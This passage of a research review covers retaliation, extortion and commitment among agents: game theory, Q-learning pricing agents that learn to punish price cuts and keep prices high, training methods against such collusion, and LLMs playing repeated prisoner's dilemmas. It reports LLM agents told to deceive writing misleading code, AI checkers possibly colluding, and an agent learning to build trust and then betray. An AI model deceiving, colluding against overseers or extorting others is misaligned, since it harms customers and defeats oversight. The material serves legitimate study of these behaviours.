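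Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that randomise. The test is easier than reading an opponent's code in practice, because the models didn't have to predict how a program responds to a defection, and nobody wrote the programs to fool a reader.

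In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that received each other's code as input. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches the models could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which can be played from the record of moves without reading the opponent's code.

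Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would win, at least with this model and these games.

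Agents may have only partial information about each other, such as knowing that they belong to the same model family. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied formal programs that receive a probability for each program they might be facing. With more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged under simulated selection. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a possible danger, because two agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

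### Extortion by a fixed program

Retaliation can also enforce an unfair division. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a class of policies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called these "zero-determinant" strategies, after a step in the proof that makes a matrix determinant equal zero. In one of their examples, A cooperates with these probabilities:

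| Previous round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 1/2 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Mutual defection yields 1 each, and under this policy A's average gain above 1 is always three times B's. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and A averages 3.73 while B averages 1.91. If B always defects, A soon stops cooperating for good and both get 1. B therefore earns most by cooperating in every round. Tit-for-tat doesn't help B, because it keeps the two payoffs equal, and under A's policy they can be equal only if both are 1.

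B could refuse to cooperate until A offers a fairer split. B would then lose 0.91 a round and A would lose 2.73, so A has good reason to give way. But if A has left a fixed program running and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", B's refusal achieves nothing. Extortion therefore works better when A cannot change the program than when A is watching and can respond.

Extortion does poorly in a large population because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 1 a round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that extortioners could break up a population of defectors, but win-stay lose-shift then displaced the extortioners. With its settings, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant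 strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) found that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, evolve into less coercive ones. In the simulations of *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations that adapt at different speeds. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and symbionts, and in one run the slow-adapting hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Software markets could have the same structure. For example, a supplier that leaves its pricing agent unchanged for a year might extort customers whose agents retrain every night, because those agents would learn to accept its terms.

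The advantage reverses if the victim keeps its strategy fixed and the extortioner adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified "unbending" policies, including win-stay lose-shift. Against these, an extortioner earns less the more unequal the split it demands, so its best choice is an equal split. They also cite experiments in which people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, which lowered both sides' payoffs. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer.

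Some language models look vulnerable to extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) matched small open models against fixed extortionate and generous programs in 30-round games. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate. Models trained to reason step by step tended to pursue short-term gains, but several became more reciprocal when reminded to maximise the total payoff over all rounds.

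### When a threat pays

Suppose A threatens B once and has bound itself to carry out the threat if B refuses. Let p be the chance that B complies, G what A gains if B does, and C what carrying out the threat costs A. The threat pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × C,

or equivalently if p is greater than C/(G + C). If A wants a concession worth $300 and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking B, it needs B to comply more than 25% of the time. If it threatens to flood B's service with requests at a cost of $3, it needs a chance of only about 1%. The harm to B appears nowhere in the formula, though it affects how likely B is to comply. Cheap, harmful threats are therefore the most tempting, and software can send them to thousands of targets at once.

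C should include any retaliation that A expects in return. If A can quietly back down after a refusal, it loses less than C, but B has less reason to believe the threat. Binding makes the threat more believable but increases A's loss if B refuses. B can also bind itself never to comply. In that case p falls to zero and A no longer gains by making the threat, provided A finds out before binding itself.

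### Two agents that both commit first

The game of chicken shows what happens if A finds out too late. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. These payoffs, A's first, come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

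If A throws out its steering wheel and B sees it, B should swerve and take 1 instead of −9. A then gets 5. Now suppose A thinks there is a chance r that B has already thrown out its own wheel without A seeing it. Assume that a driver who still has a wheel will swerve. If A commits by throwing out its wheel, it expects 5(1 − r) − 9r. If it keeps its wheel, it expects 3(1 − r) + r. Committing is better if r is below one in six. If each driver puts the chance at 10%, both commit and both get −9, although each acted sensibly given what it believed.

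Each agent has a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will therefore commit before they have thought enough about what to commit to. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. Each counts any demand for more than a fair bargain as bullying, but they use different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's ordinary demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

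One objection is that people seldom fight to the death over threats. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, but an AI system could by altering its code. He holds the general argument only tentatively. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape the race by refusing to model its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the scheme. The author now defends it only as a way to keep slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster.

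A milder commitment reduces the danger. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests binding an agent to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a stated split. In the game above, two players who can't coordinate might each dare one time in six, each averaging 2.67, so both would prefer an agreement worth 3 each. But this helps only if the agents propose compatible splits, which Kokotajlo's two systems would not do. A compulsory waiting period, during which either agent could withdraw after seeing the other's commitment, would prevent some of these crashes, though each agent might then wait for the other to withdraw first.

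In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a protected bunker, who could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed everyone entitled to order it, which removes one reason to attack the leadership first. The human crew gave some protection against a false alarm but made retaliation less certain. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter an enemy. Perimeter may also have been meant to reduce the risk of a hasty launch on an uncertain warning,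 which it could do even in secret, because leaders who trusted it had less reason to hurry.

### Making threats less destructive

Agents may fight because each knows something that the other does not. Suppose A threatens to lock B out of a service and believes B will give in within an hour, but B could manage for a week. B can tell A this, but it would make the same claim if it were weaker. If B opens its records to prove the claim, A also learns where B is vulnerable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) presents programs that disclose private information depending on what the other program has committed to do. It proves that under certain conditions such programs can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes cases in which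 conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different implementations may be incompatible. Disclosure also doesn't solve the whole problem, since two drivers in a game of chicken can crash even when both know all the payoffs.

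A surrogate goal redirects threats to something harmless instead of preventing them. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn the money instead, her cost, possible gain and chance of success stay the same. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

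Such an agent is hard to build, because a model can notice that burning the money doesn't hurt its user and refuse these threats more often than ordinary ones. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried several methods in 101 scenarios with older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The most reliable method overall had three steps. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary threat it replaced. Finally, it decided how to respond to the rewritten threat in a fresh copy of the conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. This method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both made responses to the two kinds of threat match closely, while a simple instruction did much worse.

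The experiment also tested whether the agents began to protect money from burning when nobody was making a threat. Behaviour changed by at most 1–5% under the three-step method, depending on the model, by about 9% after fine-tuning, and by more than 10% when models followed the simple instruction without reasoning first. The experiment tested only the agent receiving the threat. The proposal also requires Alice to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Otherwise, she will keep making threats about advertisements. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda adds that an agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, and so on. If each new goal has to be slightly easier to threaten, the agent could end up giving away much more.

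Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. Agreeing on a fixed outcome in chicken doesn't qualify, because a driver who expects the other to swerve expects to get 5 and will reject 3. Only making the crash less harmful doesn't qualify either. If two daring drivers got 3 each instead of −9, daring would be better whatever the other did, so both would dare and the driver who expected 5 would again get 3.

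Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead halve every payoff and add 2.5, which leaves the incentives unchanged:

| | B chooses "swerve" | B chooses "dare" |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses "swerve" | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| A chooses "dare" | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Each driver still prefers to dare exactly when the chance that the other dares is below one in six. If they play this version as they would have played the original, no outcome is worse for either driver, and a clash is far less harmful. To produce the new payoffs, the drivers first announce their choices and then carry out a binding agreement. If both announce "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. For the other combinations, they use an extra option that B would never choose on its own. It gives A 8 and B nothing, and A then transfers part of the 8 to B.

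The example depends on that extra option. Without it, three of the four outcomes already have the largest available total payoff, 6, so the players can't improve any of them. If the incentives must stay unchanged, they can't improve the crash either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that contracts with an outside party can overcome this limit in almost any game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total. The contracts need an outsider willing to bear the risk and someone to enforce them.

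*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies safe Pareto improvements to programs that read each other. If their default choices would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. Agents have to adopt such an arrangement before they bind themselves to something else, because an earlier commitment can rule out actions the arrangement requires. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people directing them, might lock in incompatible commitments first or weaken the other side's incentive to agree.

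## Experiments: retaliation that learning algorithms acquire without being told to

A learning algorithm whose only reward is its own profit can learn to punish other agents. Economists have studied this mainly in pricing, because sellers whose software punishes price cuts could keep prices high without anyone agreeing to.

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation and then choosing the action with the highest entry in every later round. After each round, the agent moves one entry part of the way toward the profit it just received plus d times the highest entry in the row for the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at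 random to find out what happens.

Suppose the agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections and a situation consists of both players' last moves. If A tends to defect again after defecting against a cooperating B, B gets 0 by cooperating in the next round and 1 by defecting, so B's table comes to favour defection in that situation. Defecting then becomes less valuable to A because it leads to a situation in which B defects. At d = 0.95, permanent cooperation is worth 60 points. A gains 2 points by defecting now, so defection stops being attractive once it leads to a situation worth less than about 57.9. B's retaliation therefore only has to lower the value of A's next situation by a little over 2 points. When training stops, B's table is a conditional retaliation policy, although B acquired it only by avoiding losses.

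### How Q-learners can move from defection to Pavlov

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two standard learners that each treat the other as a fixed part of the environment can also end up defecting permanently, and often do. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can escape this outcome under certain conditions. Their two players remember only the previous round and share a single Q-table, so each plays against an exact copy of itself.

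Both players use the same table of values and start by always defecting. The programmer has set the entry for cooperating after mutual defection optimistically, above what permanent defection is worth. As the players keep defecting, the entry for defecting falls towards its true value until it is below the optimistic one, and both switch to cooperating in the same round. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so for a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Eventually the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls below the entry for cooperating, and they keep cooperating. They have learned win-stay lose-shift, or Pavlov, which responds to a lone defection with defection.

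Pavlov can last only if d exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, d cannot be that high. Bertrand and colleagues used payoffs with a relatively smaller temptation to defect, and d = 0.6. Random moves also had to be rare, since players that chose the action with the lower entry 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. A neural network version also learned Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

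The result depends largely on the shared table, which makes both players try cooperation at the same moment. A player that tried it alone would get 0. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations with separate tables in which the players moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most often. They also found that such learners can settle only on always defect, grim trigger or Pavlov, and not on tit-for-tat.

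### The forced-deviation test

A record of steady high prices doesn't show what would happen if one seller cut its price. With trained agents, an experimenter can make one of them do it:

1. Train the agents until their behaviour settles, then stop all learning.
2. Run them without interference and record their actions and payoffs.
3. Choose a deviation that would pay if the other agent did not react.
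4. Force one agent to make that deviation once, then let it follow its own policy again.
5. Record how the other agent responds and how long both take to return to their earlier behaviour.
6. Compare the deviating agent's total payoff with its payoff in the undisturbed run.
7. Swap the roles, and repeat with other deviations and with separately trained agents.

If the other agent does nothing, no threat was deterring that deviation. If it responds and the deviating agent ends up worse off, the response is severe enough to deter. This test requires access to working copies of the agents, which a developer has before deployment and a regulator might obtain later.

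The central experiment in this research comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning sellers each chose among 15 prices, knowing both prices from the previous round, with a discount factor of d = 0.95. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximised joint profit, was about 1.93. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price for any pair of previous prices had changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds, which typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings. After learning, average profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

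The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. In a common case, where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, the other seller responded by lowering its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3–4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

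This retaliation was effective but disproportionate. After a small price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round. Calvano and colleagues take this as evidence of punishment, since a system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot. The sellers never learned grim trigger. Each seller tried random prices during training, and under grim trigger the first such trial would have trapped both in a price war. Like errors in the theory, these random trials favour policies that can recover.

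The profit gains varied with the setting:

| Setting | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, d = 0.95 | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, d = 0.35 | 16% |
| Two trained sellers, newly paired with strangers | about 20% at first |

The 16% at d = 0.35 is close to the competitive level, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price yields about 12%. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, also earned only modest gains. These controls support the view that threats kept prices up in the main experiment.

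The last row shows that sellers trained with one partner lost most of their gains with a new one, but recovered much of them with further learning in less than a tenth of the original training time. Testing an agent before use against its training partner or a copy of itself may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat an unfamiliar agent.

In Klein (2018), *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, sellers take turns setting prices, which may be closer to how pricing software operates. When only a few prices were available, Klein's Q-learners often settled on high prices backed by punishment. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices dropped step by step and then jumped back up. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have gained by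 changing its policy.

### Retaliation between trading agents

Koulouris and Campajola's agents lacked two advantages of the agents in the pricing experiments, which could see each other's prices and played on indefinitely. The two agents each had 100 units of the same asset to sell within ten trading periods. Every sale lowered the price, and part of the drop was permanent while the rest lasted only for that period. Together they would have done best by each selling ten units per period, but each could gain by selling early, before the other had pushed the price down. The agents saw past prices and their own trades but not each other's, and they remembered nothing from earlier episodes.

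Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 episodes each, using neural networks and a method that adjusts trade sizes continuously. They then stopped the learning and ran 500 test episodes per pair. In all ten pairs, both agents sold at a lower cost than in the competitive equilibrium, but at a higher cost than if they had sold evenly.

To find a deviation worth testing, the researchers trained a new agent against an opponent that replayed the average learned schedule and could not react. The new agent found a cheaper way to sell in all ten attempts. The researchers averaged its schedules and forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that average schedule. From the second period on, that agent followed its own policy again. Because both agents traded simultaneously, the other agent could not respond until the second period. In periods 2 to 5, the other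 agent sold more than it would have without the deviation, and later it sold less. Its early selling lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units left to sell.

The researchers applied two checks. The first compares the deviating agent's costs in three scenarios: no deviation, a deviation that the other agent ignores, and a deviation that the other agent punishes. The difference between the first two costs is the gain from deviating, and the difference between the last two is the loss from punishment. The loss exceeded the gain in all 10,000 test cases. That number overstates the evidence, because the researchers had removed nearly all random price movement and the 500 episodes for each pair were almost identical. The sample is effectively ten pairs of agents, with each agent in a pair tested as the deviator.

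The second check tests whether the punisher changed its selling enough to explain the deviator's loss. The researchers measured what share of its 100 units the punisher moved from one period to another, then used the price model to calculate the largest loss this shift could cause. In every pair, that loss was large enough to offset the deviator's gain, after allowing for changes in the deviator's own later trades. This adds no separate evidence of deterrence, because if the actual loss exceeds the gain, the largest possible loss must exceed it too. On its own, the second check could show only that a response was too small to deter.

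The trades changed very little. Koulouris and Campajola plot the punisher's changes on a scale marked up to 0.08 units per period. An agent can react to such a small change only if it can infer the deviation from the price, and ordinary price movements might hide it. Koulouris and Campajola suggest testing stronger price noise next.

Their agents also punished deviations where the theory of threats predicts they would not. In a game with a known last period, threats should unravel from the end. After a deviation, the punisher could also have chosen nearby schedules that would have given it a higher payoff and hurt the deviator less. The trained agent punished anyway because its policy was fixed. Training had produced something like the commitments in the previous section, without a contract or a host to enforce them.

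The researchers also counted how often the tested deviation occurred unforced during training. It became more common at first, peaked around episode 18,000 and then declined. Cases in which the other agent responded by selling more followed the same pattern. The final agents still punished the deviation when the researchers forced it. If this is deterrence, it is easy to miss, because someone watching only the later episodes would see little punishment.

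The decline may have another cause. Training steadily reduced the random variation in the agents' trades over the first 30,000 episodes, so the agents would have deviated less often by chance whether or not punishment deterred them. The forced deviations are therefore better evidence of a threat than the training history.

### High prices without threats

Learning algorithms can also reach high prices without any retaliation. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted Q-learners with no memory restricted output even more than learners that could have punished one another. Klein describes a different mechanism, found by Hansen, Misra and Pai, in which two sellers' algorithms start testing the same prices at the same time. Neither observes what happens when it undercuts the other, so neither learns that undercutting is profitable.

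High prices can also arise without retaliation or poor learning. Suppose one seller uses an algorithm that, over time, earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned. A second seller can then choose a fixed random mix of prices that never responds to the first seller. Game theorists have proved that near-monopoly prices can result, even though the second seller is maximising its own revenue and makes no threat, because the first algorithm adapts to a rival that often charges a lot.

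Other algorithms reliably compete, including those with no swap regret. An algorithm has no swap regret if, looking back, it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two students showed that two such algorithms end up at competitive prices. Threats fail between them because neither can carry one out. The choice of algorithm therefore affects prices as much as the market does, and high prices alone are poor evidence of retaliation.

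*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that even the forced-deviation test did not establish what Calvano and colleagues concluded from it. The paper studies the same algorithm with only two prices, which makes it possible to examine every strategy. The sellers did not systematically learn to collude, and a substantial share of the high final prices had no reward-and-punishment strategy behind them. Non-collusive strategies could produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut.

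They also object to how long learning takes. At d = 0.95, a profit 100 rounds from now counts for about 0.6% of the same profit today, so profits after hundreds of thousands of rounds are worth practically nothing by the sellers' own objective. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to that objective. The 2022 paper cites research by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which a slightly better learner, which also calculated what its other prices would have earned, ended up at competitive prices.

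Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that learning is slow, but answered that prices begin to rise long before it is complete and that firms could do much of the training in advance. However, when they matched trained algorithms with new partners, most of the gains disappeared at first, which weakens the second answer.

The dispute over the price path suggests that experimenters should also force a harmless change, such as a price rise, as a control. A learner visits some situations rarely, so its table may hold almost arbitrary responses to them. A forced price cut puts the other seller in an unfamiliar situation. If that seller happens to respond with a lower price, and later responses lead back to the usual one, the result looks like punishment. If it also lowers its price after the harmless change, it is not responding specifically to defection. Calvano and colleagues report that their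 sellers reacted in much the same way whether one seller changed its price or both did at once, which suggests that cheating was not the only trigger.

The trading experiment answers part of this criticism. Koulouris and Campajola first showed that their deviation was profitable against an opponent that could not react, then measured how much the reaction cost the deviator. They also checked that their agents had explored trades on both sides of the competitive quantity in every period where they had a choice. However, agents can try an action without learning its long-run value, and the researchers tested only one deviation. Their results show that independent learners can acquire an effective punishment, but not that punishment is the usual reason for high prices between algorithms.

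### Learners that shape each other

The learners described so far treat their opponents as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its actions will affect what the other agent learns. A well-known version is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts its opponent's next policy update and adjusts its own policy to do well against the updated opponent. It therefore considers how defecting will hurt it once the opponent has learned from the experience, which an ordinary learner would ignore.

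LOLA requires a lot of computation because the agent has to calculate how a change in its own policy would alter its opponent's learning. The original version also assumes the agent knows the opponent's internal parameters. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids both problems with a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average action in the same situation. The agent estimates advantages for itself and its opponent, then adds a bonus for actions that help the opponent if their past interaction has gone well for the agent, or a penalty for those actions if it has gone badly.

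Suppose A's past advantages add up to +2, and one of A's possible actions would be worth 1 more to B than A's average action. Ignoring a scaling factor, A adds 2 × 1 = 2 to its estimate of how good that action is. If B has been defecting and A's total is −2, A subtracts 2 instead. This is close to writing tit-for-tat into the learning rule, and the agents did learn tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a larger game with an orchard that could die from overharvesting, five such agents sharing the trees with two exploiters kept more trees alive for longer than five ordinary learners did.

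The method still needs the opponent's rewards, or good estimates of them, and it may fail if the opponent learns in an unexpected way. It also doesn't guarantee fair results. Against another shaper, an agent has reason to settle for reciprocity, because each can reduce what the other gains from exploitation. But a shaper can teach a simple learner that adjusts to its opponent to accept bad terms, as in the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson.

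In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained agents to influence a neural network that imitated how people learn, and then used the agents on real people. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on their objective. An agent that maximised its own earnings learned to build trust and then betray it, while one with a fairness objective steered people towards more equal payoffs.

### Training retaliation away

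A designer may instead want agents that do not retaliate. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a two-part training method called CURB.

The first penalizes an agent for treating a rival differently after the rival defects. Over the last 500 rounds, CURB compares the prices the agent charged after its rival priced below the recent median with those it charged after other rounds. It measures the difference as the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent chose each price the same share of the time in both cases and 1 if no price appears in both. The agent's reward each round is its profit minus this distance times a penalty strength, λ.

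Suppose an agent charges a high price 90% of the time after its rival has priced high, but only 20% of the time after the rival has cut its price. The rest of the time it charges a single low price. The distance between the two responses is 0.7, so with λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.35 per round. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that each seller's monopoly profit is 1. In their market, which copies that of Calvano and colleagues, competitive profit is about 0.66, so the penalty would cancel the whole gain from collusion, about 0.34.

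But an agent can also avoid the penalty by always charging a high price. If both agents do that, customers are no better off. The second part of CURB therefore adds five invented examples to each agent's training every 100 rounds. In each example, the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not respond. These examples raise the agent's estimate of what undercutting is worth.

Without CURB, the two sellers' profits were 88% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With CURB, that fell to 0.3% at λ = 0.2 and 0.2% at λ = 0.5, but a λ of 0.05 made little difference. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring profits close to the competitive level. CURB also worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between neural network agents. For comparison, the researchers trained sellers under two rules that a platform uses to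 decide which seller its customers see. Without the rule in force, those sellers earned 7% and 4% of the collusive gain.

At λ = 0.2, the invented experiences alone had almost no effect, and the penalty alone removed only part of the collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja also ran a forced-deviation test on agents trained with the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5. Ordinary sellers responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices and then raising them again, but the penalised sellers did not react. The two experiments used different penalty strengths, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that removing retaliation does not by itself restore competition, which supports critics who argue that high prices need not depend on threats.

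Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty rules out any stable arrangement between two sellers in which one punishes the other. The proof requires the penalty's strength, λ, to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit in a round, which is about 1 on their scale. They tested values only up to 0.5, so the proof does not explain their good results. It also does not rule out stable high prices without punishment. The invented experiences are meant to prevent those, but no proof guarantees that they do.

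CURB can penalise only retaliation that shows up in the last 500 rounds. If a threat works so well that nobody defects, CURB has little to measure, which is another reason to run forced deviations after training. Adoption is also an obstacle, because CURB changes how each seller's own agent learns, and a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to install it unless a regulator or a platform requires it.

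Applying CURB to the purchasing agents in the first section would have a different drawback. If A's agent could no longer withhold discount notices when B's agent exceeded its quota, B would have less reason to respect the quota. Sivachandran and Paleja note that a designer can choose which acts count as defection and so remove only the retaliation that harms outsiders. The designer would then have to distinguish cutting prices, which benefits customers, from overusing a service, which benefits only the agent that does it.

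## Experiments: which policies language models choose and which spread in a population

The sellers and traders in the previous section learned to punish by playing one game many thousands of times. A language model usually hasn't been trained on the game it plays, so its response to a defection depends on its general training and the prompt.

### Models that choose each move

Early experiments, on models from 2022 and 2023, found both unforgiving and forgiving behavior. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al.) reported that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, as if it were playing grim trigger. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana et al.) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds.

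Jung and colleagues measured retaliation in small open models as the rate at which a model cooperates after mutual cooperation minus the rate at which it cooperates after its opponent has exploited it. Tit-for-tat would score 1 and unconditional cooperation 0. The three models trained to reason step by step averaged 0.49, while the two trained mainly to follow instructions averaged −0.07. One of those two, Llama-3.1-8B, scored −0.28. It cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, so an opponent would lose nothing by defecting against it.

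Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows why the reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains. The model often supposed that its opponent would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would yield 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores what the opponent might do afterwards. A model that reasons this way behaves as if its discount factor were zero, so the threat of later retaliation can't deter it. Without a reminder to consider the whole game, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. With the reminder, the gap was 80 points, and cooperation with the generous programs stayed high throughout. The reminder did not help the instruction-following model that Jung and colleagues tried it on.

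In single-round games against strangers, both kinds of model cooperated more with opponents whose public record was good than with those whose record was bad. The difference was 53 points for the reasoning models and 37 points for the instruction-following models. A model that hardly reacts to a betrayal in its own game may therefore still withhold cooperation from a player with a bad record.

A defection that follows a defection isn't always retaliation, since a model may simply repeat its own last move. Suppose an agent cooperates with these (invented) probabilities:

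| Previous round | Chance that the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 90% |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 60% |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 20% |

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's last move and its partner's last move affect whether the agent cooperates next. Five commercial models each played against copies of themselves, in 10,000 ten-round games overall. The partner's cooperation raised the average chance that the agent would cooperate from 40% to 70%, while the agent's own cooperation raised it from 35% to 75%. The agent's own last move mattered more than its partner's in all five models. Four models still reciprocated to some degree, but the fifth, Qwen3-235B, was more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected than after it had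 cooperated.

These habits make it hard to say which policy a model is following. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on simulated games between four standard policies and used it to label the play of older models. Among the labels it gave with more than 90% confidence, win-stay lose-shift made up 34% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3.1 405B, and tit-for-tat made up 30% for Mistral Large. But the classifier could assign only those four labels, and ten rounds are often too few to tell the policies apart. If nobody defects, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all produce the same moves. Han and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, later checked whether the play of newer models matched any of the four policies exactly. About 95% of their tit-for-tat labels and 97% of their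 win-stay lose-shift labels were only the nearest fit, given to play that didn't exactly match any of the four.

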